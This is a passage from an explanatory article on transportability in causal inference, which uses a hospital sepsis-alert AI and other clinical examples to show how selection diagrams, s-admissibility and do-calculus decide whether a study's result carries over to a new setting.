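# Transportability: Checking Whether AI Findings Hold in New Settings

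## What it means for an AI finding to hold in a new setting

Transportability theory is a branch of causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect. It covers when people can use a result from one population or institution in another, and what they have to measure there before relying on it. Organisations face these questions whenever they adopt an AI system based on results from somewhere else.

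A hospital considering a sepsis alert is in this position. Sepsis is a harmful bodily response to infection, and the main treatments work better the earlier they start. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER in two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health. COMPOSER is a deep-learning model that monitors electronic health records and prompts a nurse when it predicts sepsis. In the five months after the alert went live, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital. The researchers estimated from the preceding 705 days of records that 11.4% would have died without it. The difference of 1.9 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms, is about 22 fewer deaths.

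A hospital in another city may not see the same result, which was uneven even within San Diego. Deaths fell significantly at the "safety net" hospital but not at the quaternary centre, which takes the most complex cases. In an editorial on the study, *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024) suggest that patients at the quaternary centre may have had other illnesses that prompt treatment could not overcome. That explanation is a guess, and each site had only some of the study's patients, so the contrast is weak evidence that the effects really differed. Kwong and colleagues also list the support that accompanied the software: hourly data feeds, teaching sessions for nurses, routine checks on accuracy and a plan for retraining the model. The San Diego study did not test the model without this support, so it does not show what would happen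 at a hospital that lacks it.

### Three kinds of claim

"Using the tool lowers deaths" is a claim about an effect. It compares using the tool with not using it, and each patient experiences only one of the two. To judge whether the claim holds for its own patients, a hospital needs to know how they differ from the original ones, what its staff will do when an alert appears, and how good its care already is, since a hospital that treats sepsis within the hour has less to gain from a warning.

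A claim about a model's performance concerns how well its predictions match outcomes in some set of patients, and involves no such comparison. The usual summary is the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* reports an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.945 for COMPOSER in the emergency department. A new hospital can check such a figure directly if its records include outcomes. The check is worth making because the widely used Epic sepsis model did much worse at the University of Michigan than its vendor had reported.

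People use benchmark results to make claims about capability. For example, someone might conclude that a language model can advise patients because it scores well on a fixed set of medical exam questions. This conclusion assumes that the model's answers reflect a general ability, and that this ability extends to patients who describe their symptoms badly and leave things out. Supporting it requires evidence that the test resembles the work, which neither a high score nor a large number of questions can provide.

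People often treat evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another, most often by inferring a model's effect from its performance. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical case in which this inference would hide serious harm. A cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to radiation. These patients now die sooner, which widens the survival gap between them and patients with slow-growing tumours, so the model ranks patients at least as well as it did before the centre began using it.

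The paper proves that this can happen in a simple setup, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a centre that used to treat either everyone or no one. In that setup, a rise in AUROC after deployment may accompany benefit or harm, depending on the old treatment policy and on whether the model predicts a good or a bad outcome. A model that is well calibrated before and after deployment is useless for the treatment decision, because outcomes have not changed. External validation, which tests the finished model on data from a setting where it was not developed, does not establish whether deployment helps or harms patients either.

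### Source, target and two kinds of validity

A setting consists of a population, an institution and a period. The source setting is the one in which researchers obtained a finding, and the target setting is the one in which someone wants to use it. Because a setting includes a period, the same hospital can later be a new setting for a model developed there.

A study has internal validity if its estimate is right for the population it sampled. An evaluation of another sepsis alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, reported 18.7% lower mortality among patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rates that result at serious risk of bias, because clinicians may respond faster to patients who are obviously ill, or on better-staffed shifts, and both illness and staffing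 affect survival regardless of how fast an alert is confirmed. If the estimate is biased, another hospital that uses it to predict its own results will have the same bias in its prediction.

External validity is the extent to which a study's conclusion holds outside the study. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) groups the threats to it by whether the study and its target differ in people, setting (geography, type of health centre), treatment (timing, dose, staff training) or outcome (length of follow-up, timing of measurement). Most of the statistical methods correct only for differences between people and assume that everything else is the same. That is a strong assumption for AI tools, since an alert that goes to nurses in one hospital and to doctors in another should be counted as two different treatments.

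Researchers also distinguish generalizing a result from transporting it. Degtiar and Rose call it generalizing when the study population lies inside the target population, and transporting when it lies at least partly outside. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport* (2022) gives the example of a breast cancer trial that admitted only patients with stage 2 or 3 disease, a large enough tumour and a particular hormone-receptor status. Extending the trial's result to all patients with stage 2 or 3 disease is generalizing. Other definitions differ. *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (2020) quotes one that depends on whether everyone in the target population would have been eligible for the trial, and notes that researchers who work with causal diagrams use "transportability" for any two distinct populations.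 By nearly every definition, a hospital that adopts a tool from another city is transporting.

### Diagrams, interventions and measures of accuracy

A causal diagram represents variables as points and direct causes as arrows. If a person's age (Z) affects both whether they get a treatment (X) and how they fare (Y), and the treatment also affects how they fare, the diagram has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because it means that one variable has no direct effect on another. Transportability theory compares two settings using selection diagrams, which add marks where the settings may differ.

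P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among those who happened to receive x, while P(y | do(x)) is its probability if someone intervened and gave x to everyone. For example, deaths may be common among patients who get antibiotics within minutes, because doctors rush the drugs to the sickest, even though P(death | do(early antibiotics)) is low. In the diagram, an intervention on X deletes every arrow into X and leaves the other arrows unchanged. An asterisk marks the target setting, where someone wants to use the result, so P*(y | do(x)) is the effect there.

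Two variables Y and Z are conditionally independent given a third, X, if knowing one gives no further information about the other once X is known. This is written Y ⊥ Z | X. In the diagram, variables are independent, given whatever the analyst holds fixed, when every path between them is blocked. If distance from hospital affects survival only through delay in treatment (distance → delay → survival), holding delay fixed blocks the path, so distance gives no further information about survival among patients with the same delay. Holding a common cause fixed also blocks the path between its effects. A common effect blocks the path between its causes unless it is held fixed. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but if a witness reports that at least one came up tails, learning that the first was heads means the second must have been tails.

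An effect modifier is a characteristic on which the size of an effect depends. *Variable selection for transportability* (Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical Finnish trial of a behavioural programme against cognitive decline, whose result someone wants to use in the United States. In the paper's invented equations, the programme lowers the risk of decline by 40 percentage points in people with high blood pressure and by a tenth of a point in everyone else. The average benefit is therefore about 20 points if half the population has high blood pressure and about 10 if a quarter does. A gene variant in the same example changes the risk of decline by the same amount with and without the programme. Even if the variant is far more common in one country than in the other, the programme's benefit in percentage points stays the same, though the risk ratio changes.

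The remaining terms describe accuracy. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) gives an illustrative example of a genetic marker for Alzheimer's disease. Of 1,000 people, 250 carry the marker. The disease develops in 75 of these carriers and in 34 of the 750 non-carriers.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of cases that the test flags | 75 of 109 (0.69) |
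| Specificity | Share of non-cases that the test does not flag | 716 of 891 (0.80) |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged people who are cases | 75 of 250 (0.30) |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged people who are not cases | 716 of 750 (0.95) |

A model that outputs a risk becomes a test of this sort once someone chooses a threshold. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases above non-cases across all thresholds. The AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. Among patients given a predicted risk of 40%, about 40% should have the outcome. If patients' true risks are 5% or 20% and a model predicts 10% or 40%, it ranks them as well as a model that predicts the true risks, but it is badly calibrated.

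### Two histories of one word

In clinical prediction research, "transportability" goes back to *Assessing the generalizability of prognostic information* (Justice et al., 1999). The paper called a prognostic system reproducible if it is accurate in new patients from the same population, and transportable if it is accurate in patients from "a different but plausibly related population". Accuracy included both calibration and discrimination. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) lists the types of transportability that grew out of this definition: across time, place, data collection methods, disease severity or length of follow-up.

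Justice and colleagues treated the model as a black box. In their approach, people don't need to know why a model works, and they gain trust in it as tests find it accurate in more, and more varied, settings. This suits any system that outputs probabilities, but even a long track record can have gaps. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes a model of mortality in cirrhosis that researchers developed at 115 centres and then tested on 28,670 US veterans, with an AUROC of 0.859. The veterans were 96% male, and AUROC measures only how well the model ranked them by risk, so the result doesn't establish whether the predicted risks are accurate for women.

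The other sense comes from computer science. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) credits its modern graphical form to work by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim from 2011 onward. In *External Validity* (2014), Pearl and Bareinboim complained that the literature listed "threats" to external validity but rarely stated the assumptions that would justify a transfer. They defined transportability as a "license to transfer" experimental results to a population that researchers can only observe. An effect is transportable if experimental and observational data from the source, combined with observational data from the target, uniquely determine its value in the target in every model that fits the assumed diagram. If two such models imply the same available data but different effects in the target, the effect is not transportable.

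Pearl and Bareinboim's opening example is a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the analyst can average the age-specific effects using New York's ages. The effect is transportable even though this average may differ from the Los Angeles result. The economist Charles Manski had defined external validity more strictly, as the same distribution of outcomes in the experiment and in the actual programme. Pearl and Bareinboim treat that as a special case, which they call direct transportability. Their approach requires the analyst to know, at least qualitatively, where the two populations may differ, and the estimate can be wrong if the causal diagram showing those differences is wrong.

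Justice and colleagues test whether a model is transportable, while Pearl and Bareinboim derive transportability from assumptions, possibly before anyone has data. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model sorts people into two groups, with heart-attack risks of 10% and 50%, and both figures are exactly right everywhere. Its AUROC is 0.74 in a general practice with half its patients in each group, but 0.57 in a specialist clinic where nine in ten patients belong to the high-risk group. The model has failed to transport if judged by its discrimination, yet the relation between patient characteristics and outcome, P(Y | X), has carried over without adjustment.

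van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, turns this into a general result. When a model predicts an outcome from its causes, as in much prognosis, a change in the mix of patients alters discrimination and leaves a perfectly calibrated model calibrated. When it predicts a cause from its effects, as in diagnosis from symptoms, discrimination holds and calibration shifts as the disease becomes more or less common. A model that keeps both in a new setting has probably met patients much like the old ones, which makes the result less reassuring than it looks.

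The supporting evidence is still thin. Across 1,170 validations of 342 cardiovascular models, changes in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data included no measure of calibration. Simulations support the same conclusion. In *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023) generated artificial patients from a causal diagram fitted to data on 1,737 people, then changed the patients' ages, genes or biology. Models that relied on consequences of the disease lost more calibration than models that relied on its causes, but their AUROC tended to rise, so a hospital that looked only at AUROC would have chosen the models whose risk estimates had become less reliable.

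Choosing which measure to carry over to a new setting requires a causal assumption. In a constructed example, Sadatsafavi and colleagues move their Alzheimer's marker from a population in which 109 people per 1,000 develop the disease to one in which 176 do. A clinic that keeps the old positive predictive value tells carriers that their risk is 30%, while one that keeps the old sensitivity and specificity and adjusts for the higher prevalence tells them 43%. The true risk is 40%, but a clinic that knew only the prevalence could not work this out, because the answer depends on which causes of the disease became more common.

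## Drawing the differences between two settings: selection diagrams

To build a selection diagram, an analyst first draws one causal diagram that holds in both settings. The analyst then adds a selection node, S, with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism may differ between source and target.

The mechanism of a variable V is the process that sets its value. Pearl and Bareinboim write it as v = f(parents, u), where the parents are the variables with arrows into V, and u stands for everything else that influences V. V gets an S node if f or the distribution of u might differ between the settings. A variable's distribution can therefore differ between the settings even if the variable has no S node. Suppose New Yorkers are older than people in Los Angeles and so die more often, but people of the same age face the same risk of death in both cities. Age gets an S node, but death doesn't because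 its mechanism is the same in both cities.

S is an unmeasured variable that indicates the setting. It has one value for the source and another, s*, for the target, so we can also write the effect in the target, P*(y | do(x)), as P(y | do(x), s*). Whether the effect carries over depends on whether S and Y are independent, which an analyst can check by tracing paths through the diagram.

Leaving out an S node is a stronger assumption than adding one. An S node means only that a mechanism might differ between the two settings, while its absence means that the mechanism is the same in both. An analyst who put S nodes on every variable would assume nothing about what the settings share, so they could use nothing from the source and would have to work out the effect from the target's own data.

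The method also assumes that the two settings share a diagram. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* gives the standard requirements: the same variables, the same arrows and a known list of the mechanisms that may have changed. Pearl and Bareinboim note that analysts can relax the requirement of identical arrows, but not if cause and effect are reversed between the settings.

### Three standard cases

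Pearl and Bareinboim introduce the method with three cases. One is the transfer from Los Angeles to New York, with age as Z. Older people seek treatment (X) more often and have different outcomes (Y), so the diagram has the arrows Z → X and Z → Y, along with X → Y for the effect of treatment. New Yorkers are older, so an S node points to Z. Since no S node points to Y, the analyst assumes that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities.

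Now suppose Z is language proficiency, and the study did not record age. Proficiency affects neither treatment nor outcome, and is related to them only because age influences all three. New Yorkers are more proficient. If this is because they learn the language younger, S points to Z and the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, but if it is because they are older, S points to age and the result does not apply unchanged.

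Suppose the treatment helps 20 in every 100 older people and no younger ones. Half the people in Los Angeles are old, so the average benefit there is 10 in 100. In that city, 80% of older people and 20% of younger people are proficient, or half of everyone. In New York, 65% of people are proficient. New York could have the same age mix as Los Angeles but with half its younger people proficient, in which case the benefit would still be 10 in 100. Or three-quarters of its people could be old, with the same proficiency rate in each age group as in Los Angeles, in which case the benefit would be 15 in 100. An analyst who adjusted for proficiency as if it were age would get 11.8 in 100, which is wrong in both cases. The analyst can't tell the two cases apart from a survey of language skills alone, and has to know why the cities differ.

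In the remaining case, Z lies between treatment and outcome. A drug lowers cholesterol, which lowers the risk of heart disease (X → Z → Y), and the drug may also affect the heart in other ways (X → Y). The source and target can be the same place at two times. Once a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, companies start selling other products that lower it, and the drug may then change people's cholesterol by a different amount. An arrow S → Z, with no S node pointing to Y, means that the drug's effect on cholesterol may have changed, but the risk at a given cholesterol level has not, either for people who take the drug or for people who don't.

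Here too the analyst needs to know why a difference exists. If an unrecorded habit affects both whether people take the drug and their cholesterol, a change in that habit would alter the observed relation between the drug and cholesterol, even though the drug worked just as before.

### A diagram for a sepsis alert

The same steps work for a hospital that wants to use another hospital's results with a sepsis alert. A simple diagram has five variables:

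- X: the alert, which the system sends or withholds
- Z: whether a nurse is available to respond
- M: the response time, from the first signs of sepsis to treatment
- Y: death
- L: the recorded label, meaning whether the hospital's records class the patient as a sepsis case

The alert and the nurse both affect response time (X → M and Z → M), and response time affects survival (M → Y). An available nurse may also save patients in other ways, such as by noticing a fall in blood pressure, so the diagram includes Z → Y. It also includes M → L, because staff who respond quickly order the tests and antibiotics that many definitions of sepsis rely on. Each S node represents a different practical problem.

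| S points to | A real difference it could stand for | What leaving it out assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Z, nurse available | The target has fewer nurses per patient at night | Nurses are available equally often |
| M, response time | The target's pharmacy takes longer to deliver antibiotics | With the same alert and the same nurse cover, treatment starts equally fast |
| L, recorded label | One hospital uses billing codes, the other laboratory results and drug orders | Both hospitals would class the same patient in the same way |
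| Y, death | Bacteria at the target more often resist the usual antibiotics | The same delay, with the same nurse cover, carries the same risk of death |

Slow responses at the target could come from a shortage of nurses or from a slow pharmacy. Response times alone would not show which, so the hospital would have to check its staffing records before deciding where to draw S.

The diagram also treats patients as separate, but on a real ward an alert for one patient can take a nurse away from another. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) extends selection diagrams to cases where treating one person affects others. It uses two selection nodes because networks can differ both in who belongs to them and in how their members are connected.

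### S-admissibility

After adding the S nodes, the analyst looks for measurements that would make up for the differences between the settings. To test a set of measured variables T, the analyst deletes the arrows into the treatment X, holds X and T fixed, and checks whether every path from an S node to the outcome Y is blocked. If so, (Y ⊥ S | T, X) holds in the modified diagram, and T is called s-admissible. People with the same values of T then respond to the treatment in the same way in both settings.

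When the cities differ in age, age passes this test. When they differ only in how people acquire language skills, the empty set passes, so the analyst needs no measurements. The path S → proficiency ← age → Y is blocked because proficiency is a common effect of S and age. Holding proficiency fixed opens the path, which is why adjusting for it gave a wrong answer.

For the alert, the result depends on where S points:

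- **Nurse available (Z).** Z itself is s-admissible. If the trial reported the alert's effect separately for patients with and without an available nurse, the target hospital could use those two results.
- **Response time (M).** Holding M fixed blocks S → M → Y but opens S → M ← Z → Y. In practical terms, a patient who gets antibiotics quickly despite a slow pharmacy probably had a nurse available, and that nurse may have helped in other ways too. M and Z together are s-admissible in this diagram. They no longer are if sicker patients get faster treatment and also die more often, unless the hospitals measure how sick patients were.
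- **Recorded label (L).** The empty set is s-admissible, because L has no effect on death. However, a study that counts only patients with a sepsis label is holding L fixed, which opens S → L ← M → Y. The San Diego death rates are open to this problem because they cover only sepsis patients.
- **Death (Y).** No set is s-admissible, because S points directly at the outcome. The analyst can sometimes rescue the transfer by naming the cause of the difference. If antibiotic resistance is the only reason, they can add it to the diagram and move S there, and a record of which patients had resistant infections then does the job.

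An S node that points to the alert itself causes no problem. Hospitals may differ in which patients would ordinarily get alerts, but a trial that assigns alerts at random removes the influence of that difference. An S node that points to response time is harder to handle, because the alert changes response time. Mehrotra and colleagues restrict their advice on choosing variables to S nodes on things the treatment does not affect, since the other kind requires more measurements and assumptions.

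The test can also require more variables than the hospital needs. Pearl and Bareinboim call their results a "worst case analysis" because the results allow for any variable to change the size of the effect. In Mehrotra and colleagues' example of a Finnish programme against cognitive decline, the s-admissible set contains both blood pressure and the gene variant, although the difference in risk depends only on blood pressure. To leave the gene out, an analyst would have to know how the variables combine as well as which arrows exist.

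### The objection that nobody knows the true diagram

All of this depends on drawing the right diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that knowing which mechanisms two populations share is harder than knowing the causal structure of one. This objection to the method came up in July 2012, when Bareinboim, then a doctoral student working with Pearl, debated the statistician Andrew Gelman on Gelman's blog.

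Gelman preferred hierarchical modelling, which treats the effects in different settings as related quantities that vary. In *Hierarchical modeling as a framework for extrapolation* (2012), he had applied it to a colleague's problem of making predictions about a new building from data on 52 others. One could assume that the new building is just like the others (complete pooling) or ignore the others (no pooling). A hierarchical model does something in between, called partial pooling, in which the variation between buildings determines how much the old data count.

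Suppose an alert has prevented an average of 2 deaths per 100 patients at many hospitals, and a small trial at a new hospital gives an estimate of 5, with a standard error of 2. We can combine these results without declaring any mechanism the same or different, by weighting the trial according to how much the true effects vary between hospitals. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1, the trial gets a weight of (1/2²) / (1/2² + 1/1²) = 0.2, and the estimate for the new hospital is 2.6. If the standard deviation is 4, the weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 4.4.

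In the exchange, posted as *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models*, Gelman argued that experimental results from one population can always help to estimate an effect in another if the two are connected in some way. Bareinboim challenged hierarchical modellers to solve the three standard cases, especially the language case. Gelman found real applications more convincing than toy problems. Bareinboim (2012) then wrote that he had not understood the method, probably because Gelman had given no examples. In a follow-up, *Examples of the use of hierarchical modeling to generalize to new settings* (2012), Gelman pointed to his work on home radon, redistricting and toxicology. He also wrote that causal graphs focus on conditional independence, and that the problems he works on have "little to no" conditional independence.

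Bareinboim's challenge shows that partial pooling alone is not enough to choose the right adjustment, because we can know how much effects vary between cities without knowing whether New Yorkers are older or learn the language sooner. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) similarly accused meta-analysis of "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". He proposed using selection diagrams to decide which studies can be averaged and which can supply only part of the answer.

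But selection diagrams also have a gap, because an S node doesn't show how large a difference is. If delay is slightly more dangerous at one hospital than at another, S points to death and the test fails, just as it would if the hospitals had nothing in common. A hierarchical model would still use the old result, with a wider margin of error, but it needs results from several settings to estimate that margin. Gelman suggested making a reasonable guess at the variation when there are only two settings, but for an AI tool with one or two trials, the answer would depend heavily on that guess. Konrad, a reader of the blog, proposed combining the approaches by treating the mechanisms that differ as draws from a common distribution, and Gelman said he would be happy to see such models.

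Another reader, Matt, objected, "You never know the graph." He argued that with more than a handful of variables, even experts can rule out only a small share of the possible diagrams. Bareinboim replied that an analyst who knows nothing can connect every variable to every other, and that the purpose of a diagram is to let others scrutinize what little people do know. Matt answered that causal diagrams cannot contain loops, so the analyst must choose a direction for every arrow even in a fully connected diagram. That is a fair point, but it is less of a problem for the alert because the order of events determines most of the directions.

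Bareinboim's stronger argument is that researchers who avoid diagrams still make the assumptions. A hospital that expects San Diego's reduction of 1.9 percentage points has assumed that any differences in staffing, response times and patients either do not exist or do not matter. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A diagram at least lets the hospital's own nurses and pharmacists see the assumptions and correct them. The assumptions can still be false, and the language case shows that a wrong diagram can fit the data as well as the right one.

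Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2025), in *Transportability without Graphs*, present a method that does not need the diagram in some cases. For a given set of patient characteristics, it compares outcomes in the source trial with outcomes in the target's ordinary records, among people with the same characteristics and treatment. A match suggests that the set is s-admissible and also accounts for who gets treated at the target. The method assumes that two biases have not cancelled out by coincidence. If it finds no suitable set, it gives no estimate, even in some cases where an analyst who knew the diagram could have transported the effect. It performed well on simulated and partly simulated data. But it needs target records of both treated and untreated patients, so a hospital that has never run the alert cannot use it.

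## Deriving the transport formula, and when none exists

The effect in the target, P(y | do(x), s*), combines an intervention with the target setting. No data exist on that combination, because the trial took place in the source and the target has only ordinary records. The analyst therefore tries to rewrite the expression so that do(x) and s* never appear in the same term. Terms with do(x) can then be estimated from the source trial, and terms with s* from the target's records. If this works, the result is a transport formula, which specifies what to measure in each setting and how to combine the measurements.

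### The three rules of do-calculus

Analysts rewrite the expression with do-calculus, a set of three rules that Pearl introduced in 1995. Each rule allows one kind of change if the diagram passes a test of independence. In the rules, X, Y, Z and W stand for any non-overlapping sets of variables, and W can be empty. The examples use the diagram for the sepsis alert.

- Rule 1 lets the analyst drop an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⊥ Z | X, W in the diagram without the arrows into X. For example, if we know how quickly a patient got treatment, the recorded label tells us nothing more about the risk of death.
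- Rule 2 lets the analyst replace an action with an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if Y ⊥ Z | X, W in the diagram without the arrows into X or out of Z. Deleting the arrows out of Z removes its effects, so any link that remains between Z and Y comes from somewhere else, such as a common cause. If no link remains, wards that happen to have a free nurse show what would happen if managers provided one.
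- Rule 3 lets the analyst drop an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⊥ Z | X, W in the diagram without the arrows into X or into Z. (Any member of Z that is a direct or indirect cause of W keeps its incoming arrows.) This covers actions that have no effect on the outcome. Changing the label in a patient's record, for instance, does not change whether the patient dies.

### When the settings differ before the tool acts

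Suppose the two hospitals differ only in how often a nurse is available (Z), so the one S node points to Z. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, derive the formula for this kind of difference in a few lines:

1. P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*). This follows from the definition of the S node and assumes that the selection diagram is right.
2. = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*). This step splits the patients by nurse cover and averages over the groups. It needs only ordinary probability theory.
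3. = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), s*). Rule 1 removes s* from the first term. It requires Z to be s-admissible, as it is in this diagram.
4. = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | s*). Rule 3 removes do(x) from the second term. It assumes that the alert does not change whether a nurse is available.
5. = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z). This only changes the notation, since P*(z) means P(z | s*).

The first term comes from the source trial's separate results for patients with and without an available nurse. The second is the target hospital's nurse cover, which it can read from its staffing records. The formula doesn't include response time or the recorded label, so nobody has to measure them. The source trial must also have included both kinds of patient, a condition called overlap, because a trial in which every ward had a free nurse could not show what the alert does without one.

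To see how much the adjustment can matter, suppose that 10% of patients die without the alert and 6% with it where a nurse is free, and that 14% and 13.5% die where none is. The alert then cuts deaths by 4 percentage points in the first case and 0.5 in the second. At the source, nurses are free on 80% of wards, and at the target on 30%. If all wards have the same number of patients, the formula gives these results:

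| | Source (80% of wards) | Target (30% of wards) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without the alert | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| Deaths with the alert | 7.5% | 11.25% |
| Reduction | 3.3 points | 1.55 points |

The target should expect less than half the benefit that the source saw. Some hospitals might instead apply the source's 31% relative reduction to the target's higher death rate. This would predict a reduction of 3.9 percentage points, about two and a half times the correct figure. The prediction is larger than the benefit at the source because more of the target's patients die, but the nurse shortage that raises the target's death rate also makes the alert less useful.

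Demographers have used this kind of weighting, called standardization, for about a century. The derivation adds the conditions under which it is justified. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2023) applies it to a trial of remedial teaching in two Indian cities, Vadodara and Mumbai. The programme improved children's language skills less in Mumbai, where families were richer and children already read better. If family income is the only difference that matters, researchers could predict the effect in Mumbai without a second trial. They would weight the effect at each income level in Vadodara by the share of Mumbai families at that level.

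For an AI alert, the fourth step may be the weakest. Nurses who check many false alarms are less often free, so the alert could reduce nurse cover. If cover at the target fell from 30% to 20% of wards after the alert went live, 12% of patients would die with the alert, compared with 12.8% without it. The benefit would be 0.8 percentage points instead of 1.55. The alert would then affect deaths partly through nurse cover, so the hospital would need another formula.

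### When the settings differ in an intermediate step

Now let Z be a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the outcome, such as cholesterol in a drug trial or response time after an alert. An S node points to Z. The first three lines of the derivation stay the same, provided that Z is s-admissible:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), s*)

Rule 3 can't remove do(x) from the last term, because the treatment does affect Z. If the treatment and Z have no common cause, however, Rule 2 allows the analyst to replace do(x) with an observed x. This gives the second transport formula:

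P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

The weights are now P*(z | x), the distribution of Z among people in the target who received x. A drug company can estimate them if doctors in the target already prescribe the drug. A hospital that has never used an alert can't estimate them from its records when x is "alert sent", because it has no such patients.

Consider only wards with a free nurse, and suppose that 5% of patients die if treatment starts within an hour and 15% if it starts later. At the source, the alert raises the share of patients treated within an hour from 50% to 90%, which cuts deaths from 10% to 6%. The target has a slow pharmacy, so it treats only 30% within an hour, and 12% die. If the alert raised that share to 70%, deaths would fall by 4 points, as they did at the source. If the pharmacy limited the share to 40%, deaths would fall by 1 point. The target's existing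 records fit both possibilities equally well.

The hospital therefore needs a local pilot. Pearl and Bareinboim note that investigators can sometimes run a second randomized experiment in the target to measure the effect of the treatment on Z. This costs more than observation, but it yields P*(z | do(x)) directly, so it works even if the treatment and Z have a common cause in ordinary practice.

A pilot that measures response times can be much smaller than one that measures deaths. With the conventional 80% power and 5% significance level, a trial would need about 350 patients per arm to detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share treated within an hour. Detecting the resulting fall in deaths from 12% to 11% would require about 16,000 per arm. The smaller pilot relies on the source's figures for the risk of death at each response time, and unrecorded differences in how sick patients were could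 distort those figures.

Who takes part in the pilot also matters. Hünermund and Bareinboim note that pilot programmes in development economics often employ unusually well-qualified staff, whom the organisers can't find in sufficient numbers for the full programme. A hospital that tests an alert with its most enthusiastic nurses would measure a P*(z | do(x)) that doesn't apply to the rest of its wards.

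Sometimes a hospital can avoid a pilot by dividing the intermediate step into smaller ones. Suppose the alert prompts a doctor to order antibiotics (W), the pharmacy delivers them (Z), and only the delivery differs between the hospitals. Pearl and Bareinboim derive a formula for diagrams of this shape:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P(w | do(x)) P*(z | w)

The source trial shows how the alert changes doctors' orders, and the target's ordinary records show how long deliveries take after an order. Suppose the alert raises the share of early orders from 50% to 90%. At the target, half of early orders and a tenth of late ones lead to treatment within an hour. The alert would then raise the share treated within an hour from 30% to 46%, and deaths would fall by 1.6 points, from 12% to 10.4%. But this assumes that doctors at the target react to the alert as doctors at the source did. If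 they might trust it less, an S node points to W as well, and the hospital again needs a pilot.

### A diagram for which no formula exists

Proving that an effect is not transportable requires two models that fit the diagram and the available data but imply different effects in the target setting. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) construct such a pair for the smallest diagram that rules out transport. In this diagram, a treatment X affects an outcome Y, a hidden variable U affects both, and an S node points to Y.

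Let every variable be 0 or 1, and let U be 1 for half of the people in each setting. In ordinary practice, people with U = 1 get the treatment and people with U = 0 do not, so X always equals U. In the source, Y is 1 when X and U differ. The two models differ only in how Y arises in the target. In model 1, Y is 1 when X and U are the same. In model 2, Y is 1 for everyone.

| U | X | Y in the source (both models) | Y in the target, model 1 | Y in the target, model 2 | When this combination occurs |
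|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Ordinary practice and trials |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Ordinary practice and trials |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Trials only |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Trials only |

The models make the same predictions for the source's ordinary records, for a trial in the source, and for the target's ordinary records, in which everyone has Y = 1. But if researchers gave everyone in the target the treatment, half would have Y = 1 in model 1 and all would in model 2. (The printed proof swaps these two values, which doesn't affect the argument.) Since the same data fit both models, no calculation from those data can be right in both cases, however many patients the researchers study.

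These models are artificial, and an S node on the outcome is an obvious warning sign. Transport can also fail, less obviously, when S points only to a measured background variable. Hünermund and Bareinboim show that their formula for the teaching programme fails if a hidden factor affects both family income and children's results. Holding income fixed then opens a path from S through the hidden factor to the outcome, and they report that transport is impossible in that diagram.

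The alert has the same weakness. Suppose half the patients at each hospital are frail, but neither hospital records which ones. Frail patients need more nursing, which can leave nurses less free. Their signs of sepsis are also harder to spot. The source hospital has enough staff that nurses are free for 80% of frail patients and 80% of robust ones. At the target hospital, nurses are free for 30% of patients, all of them robust.

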